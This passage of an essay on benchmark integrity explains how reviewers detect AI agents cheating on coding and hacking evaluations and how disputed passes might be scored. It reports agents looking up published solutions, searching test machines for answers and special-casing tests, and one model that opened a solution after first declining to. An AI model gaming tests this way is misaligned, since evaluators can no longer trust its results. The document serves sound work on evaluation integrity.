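The reviewer should predict the details from the issue and the old code before opening the tests. Here the reviewer would probably predict `get_annotation` but not `infer_node`. The pass therefore needs an explanation, but it doesn't yet show that the agent cheated.

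The reviewer next traces the source of each detail, for example by searching the transcript for the first appearance of `infer_node`. If it first appears in the source code of a newer Pylint release that the agent had installed, the agent looked it up. If, in the agent's reasoning, it describes `infer_node` as a function that Pylint already has, although the old code doesn't contain it, memory is the best explanation. Often the name will first appear in the agent's first draft. The reviewer can then check whether the agent had already read `get_visibility` and the existing `infer` method, which would make an honest choice more plausible without proving it.

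The third step is to test the patch on cases that the hidden tests don't cover. The reviewer could change the user's example to `count: int = None`, add an argument without a type hint, and draw the diagram for a new class. A function that handles only the tested values will fail, so the results show whether the patch special-cases the tests. A patch that works on the new cases is good engineering, regardless of where the names came from.

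Finally, the reviewer repeats the run several times without access to the web or the repository's later history. If the agent keeps writing `infer_node`, it can produce the name without looking it up. If it never writes the name again, the reviewer should reread the transcript for a source missed the first time.

Repeat runs can also help show whether an agent remembered a name or followed the repository's naming pattern. The reviewer could rename `get_visibility` to `visibility_of` throughout a copy of the repository, and rename the other `get_` functions the same way. An agent that follows local patterns should then tend to write `annotation_of`. If it still writes `get_annotation` and `infer_node` in most runs, it probably isn't taking them from the surrounding code, though `get_annotation` is common enough that the agent could have guessed it.

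| What the reviewer finds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The names first appear in a later release that the agent opened | Solution lookup |
| The reasoning treats the new functions as already part of Pylint | Probably memory |
| The code works only for the tested values | Special-casing |
| The names change when the surrounding pattern changes, and the transcript shows no lookup | Probably inferred from the code |
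| The code is general, the transcript shows no source and the repeat runs vary | Undetermined |

"Undetermined" will probably be a common verdict for this task. The second name is unusual, which makes it more likely that it was recalled from memory. But the function wraps a method called `infer` and operates on a node, Pylint's word for a piece of parsed code, so a developer who had just read that method could have chosen the same name.

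## Rules for agents and the scoring of disputed passes

A reviewer can leave a run undetermined, but evaluators still have to score it. They will have fewer undetermined runs if they tell agents clearly what is allowed, and they need a consistent way to score those that remain.

### CAISI's rewritten rules

CAISI has since rewritten the prompts whose rules it found missing or too broad. The old prompt for CVE-Bench limited agents to "the information, files, and machine instances provided to you", with a warning that they would "fail the interview" if they looked up public exploits or further details of the vulnerability.

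| Question | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| May the agent download the target's source code? | No, if read literally | Yes |
| May it look up analyses of the vulnerability, or code that exploits it? | No | No |
| Must it use the vulnerability named in the task? | Not stated | Yes, and any other route counts as a failure |

The last rule settles a case that reviewers could otherwise argue about. An agent told to crash a server might flood it with requests without exploiting the vulnerability. Under the new prompt, which the agent receives before it starts, this ends the task but counts as a failed attempt.

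CAISI advises evaluators to state "all and only the rules that evaluators intend to enforce". A missing rule rewards models that exploit the gap, while an unnecessary one stops obedient models from using methods a human expert would use. CAISI also puts its rules in labelled blocks and keeps hints out of them, so that agents can tell the two apart.

A similar block for pylint-4551 might allow the agent to read the repository and the documentation of its dependencies, but not later releases of Pylint. An agent that installed the current release and copied `get_annotation` would clearly have broken that rule. The rule can't stop an agent from recalling the fix from its training, however. To prevent lookup, CAISI no longer relies only on agents obeying the rules and now runs its coding evaluations fully offline.

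### Zero2Repo's instructions and interface contract

Some benchmarks state both the rules and the details that the tests require. In *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), agents start with an empty folder and must rebuild an open-source project from a description. The instructions state that hidden tests will grade the result and add, "Do not look for them, and do not special-case any test". Agents may use general-purpose libraries, but they may not download or copy an existing version of the product, or check their answers against a version bundled with the programming language. The team found this last loophole while validating its tasks.

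A public document called the Interface Contract lists the names, arguments, return types and error types that the tests use. For one task, a parser for the configuration file format TOML, the contract gives the function as `loads(s, *, parse_float=float)`. It specifies a `TypeError` if the input isn't text and a `ValueError` if the user's own number converter returns a list. The click task whose tests required an unstated `TypeError` would have been fair with a contract like this.

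The team also rewrote the original projects' tests so that they no longer depended on private functions, and reviewers checked that the public documents stated every behaviour the tests examine. Even so, the best of 18 combinations of model and agent software solved only 15 of the 17 tasks, and none solved the navigation filter. Of the 121 failed attempts that were graded in full, 95 passed at least 90% of the tests. When agents come that close and a single failed test means failing the task, one error type missing from the documents could easily decide the result.

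### What a benchmark loses by stating everything

The contract removes little from what Zero2Repo tests because an empty folder has no conventions to read. It would remove more from a benchmark built on existing repositories. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) added requirements and interfaces to *SWE-Bench Pro* so that a valid solution wouldn't fail over a name. They accept that this tests whether a model can write a repair "after being given significant details", and not whether it can resolve ambiguity. For example, if the description of pylint-4551 listed `get_annotation`, an agent would not need to notice `get_visibility`.

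In *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, Jonathan Gabor argues that this loss is serious. Gabor asked GPT-5 mini to write a minimal version of Git, the version-control program. The result passed some simple tests, but it dangerously let users commit and modify files outside the repository. When Gabor ran the newer GPT-5.2-Codex a few times, it made the same mistake in 75% of runs. The instructions hadn't mentioned this danger, so Gabor, as an auditor, would have called a test for it too strict. Adding the requirement to the instructions would make the test fair, but a task that lists every such danger measures little more than instruction following.

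One reader replied that a sensible developer might leave this protection out of a first version. Gabor's argument is still convincing for requirements that most developers would think of themselves, which are the ones Gabor particularly wants benchmarks to leave unstated. Most developers would agree, for example, that a version-control program shouldn't overwrite unrelated files. The argument is much weaker for names, because hardly any developers would independently choose `infer_node`.

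*AfterVibe* (2026) takes the middle position that a specification should be concrete only about facts the agent can't discover from its environment. By this standard, `infer_node` belongs in the specification. `get_annotation` is a harder case because the code suggests that name but doesn't rule out `annotation_of`.

Benchmarks can also disclose much less than they usually do. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) proposes listing only the new names that are defined in the solution and used in the tests, or the reverse. For each name, the agent learns what kind of thing it is, which file it belongs in and how to call it. For one task in Ansible, a tool for managing servers, the hint gives the function `get_best_parsable_locale`, its file and its arguments. A fuller hint would also include the shell command to run and the language settings to prefer, and would be thirteen times as long.

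On 131 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, this method disclosed an average of 1.2 names per task, compared with 17.2 for a selection modelled on the benchmark's own. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 91 of the tasks with the short list and between 92 and 95 with three longer ones. With one run per task, chance could explain a gap that small. The short list would have given agents both new names in pylint-4551. But it covers only names, so it wouldn't have disclosed that the diagram should show `Optional[str]`, or that Django's date widget should return `"0-0-0"`.

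Another option is to leave the request vague and grade the agent's understanding separately. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) keeps the original request and collects its implicit requirements from development records. These requirements serve as a reference for judging whether the agent worked them out. A benchmark could test conventions this way without failing an agent's whole solution for using the wrong name.

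### An experiment with anti-cheating prompts

Clear rules help only if agents follow them. Dreadnode, a company that sells an AI security platform, tested whether they do, using 22 models from seven providers. Each model attempted 23 Cybench hacking challenges with web access, once under each of three prompts. The baseline prompt had no rule against cheating. The standard prompt told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search the internet for the solution or read it from the test machine. The severe prompt listed the prohibited actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure. Language models, pattern-matching software and a human reviewer then audited all 1,518 transcripts. The table omits one model's standard run, in which it mostly quit without trying.

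| Prompt | Tasks with attempted cheating | Passes | Passes with cheating | Tasks solved without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.0% | 210 | 78 | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 204 | 30 | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 185 | 11 | 34.4% |

Many of the baseline cases were disputable because nobody had told the models not to search. The three-sentence standard prompt cut the number of attempts by almost half, and those that remained were clear violations. In seven runs under the severe prompt, the model mentioned the rule before breaking it. Qwen 3.6 Plus at first declined to read a published solution, then opened it about 80 messages later, after its own solutions had failed.

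The prompts worked better against some methods of cheating than others. Cases of web cheating fell from 161 under the baseline prompt to 25 under the severe one, while cases of searching the test machine for answers rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that hadn't searched the machine before did so under the severe prompt.

Dreadnode's two accounts differ on whether the prompts ever increased cheating. The blog version of *Every Model Cheats* reports that they did in four models, but the full paper is more cautious. The largest increase was in Gemini 3 Flash, which attempted to cheat on 7 tasks under the baseline prompt, 16 under the standard one and none under the severe one. Its sessions under the standard prompt were also unusually long, and the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from one cheated pass to two under the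 standard prompt, and Qwen3 Coder Next went from none to two under the severe one. *Every Model Cheats* estimates that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks by chance alone, so the prompts may not have increased cheating.

The exact rates probably don't carry over to coding, because these were hacking tasks and Dreadnode has a commercial interest in AI security. The general result probably does, since Ludwig and colleagues found that a written instruction lowered scores on a coding benchmark almost as much as closing the network did.

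### Four ways to count a disputed pass

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and has 70 undisputed passes, 10 disputed passes and 20 failures. A second agent has 75 undisputed passes and 25 failures. The table also gives METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon (the length of task a model completes about half the time), with 95% confidence intervals where METR reports them.

| Treatment of disputed passes | First agent | Second agent | GPT-5.6 Sol |
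|---|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 80% | 75% | Over 270 hours |
| Count as failures | 70% | 75% | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Drop | 78% (70 of 90) | 75% | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Report a range | 70–80% | 75% | 11.3 to over 270 hours |

The first agent wins under two of these rules and loses under one with the same work. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. METR had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and it doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but had to rely instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

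Dropping the disputed passes assumes that the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. In the example, this credits it with about 8 of the 10. Agents often cheat after getting stuck, so the dropped tasks are likely to be harder than average. METR lost all its data on several long tasks by dropping runs, which is why the interval is so wide. In Dreadnode's results, Claude Opus 4.8 attempted to cheat on 15 of the 23 challenges under the baseline prompt and solved the other 8 honestly, so dropping every run with attempted cheating would give it a perfect score.

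Counting disputed passes as failures can hide real ability. By that rule, Opus 4.8 solved only 8 challenges under the baseline prompt, but it solved 20 honestly under the standard prompt. GPT-5.4 went from 2 honest solutions to 9. Counting disputed passes as successes can be just as wrong. Seven models passed a challenge called failproof under the baseline prompt, all by cheating, and no model solved it honestly under any prompt.

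A range avoids both errors but may not show which agent is better. In the example, the second agent's 75% falls inside the first agent's range. Evaluators can narrow the range by repeating the disputed tasks with the shortcut closed. If the first agent then solves 6 of the 10, 76% is a reasonable estimate. Faulty tests can widen the range. If 5 of the 20 failures were correct patches rejected for using a name like `annotation_of`, the upper end would rise to 85%.

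CAISI suggests discarding rule-breaking runs when they are rare and automatically marking them as failures when they are common. Marking a run as a failure is easiest to defend when the prompt stated both the rule and the penalty, as the new CVE-Bench prompt does. Reporting a range of scores is fairer when no rule existed, or when nobody can tell whether the agent remembered a name or inferred it.

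### Audit trails for leaderboards

Readers can choose between these counts only if the leaderboard publishes enough information to calculate them. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Leaderboards would publish each score with the results of any task audit, the hidden requirements in the tests and the steps taken against leakage. They would also report a separate score for any cleaner part of the benchmark. Ganhotra wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks, such as one on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 without describing how it had built or checked the tasks.

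The second score can differ a lot from the first. On average, the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved about 75% of all tasks, but 88% of those that Aggarwal and Hu's judges hadn't flagged. Outsiders can't calculate such a score from OpenAI's own audits because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks. A cleaner subset still needs leakage checks, since an agent can look up the fix for a fair task as easily as for an unfair one.

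Published records have already exposed errors. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined an airline customer service benchmark on which a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that didn't trigger grading, so the leaderboard recorded about half of its runs as failures without grading them. Grading those runs by the benchmark's own rule closed the gap. Liu recommends that leaderboards report what fraction of runs they graded.

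Few benchmarks come close to this standard. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluations. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for the four on older, static benchmarks. Ghaderi was the only scorer, so the exact figures are tentative.

One objection is that auditing tasks and checking transcripts takes a lot of work. The engineers who audited SWE-Bench Pro for OpenAI completed 1,430 reviews, five for each flagged task. A team needs to audit the tasks only once per version, and language models can do much of that work, but the team has to check transcripts for every new model. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes, and warns that the extra work of dealing with cheating delays reliable results.

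An audit trail could also help agents cheat. Any agent with web access could look up a public list of hidden requirements, and the list could end up in training data. This matters more for a benchmark with private tests than for SWE-bench, whose tests and reference fixes are already public. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for only a representative subset of tasks and sharing solutions only on request. The maintainers of a private benchmark could also publish how many tests depend on an unstated name or message without revealing which ones, though readers couldn't check the number.
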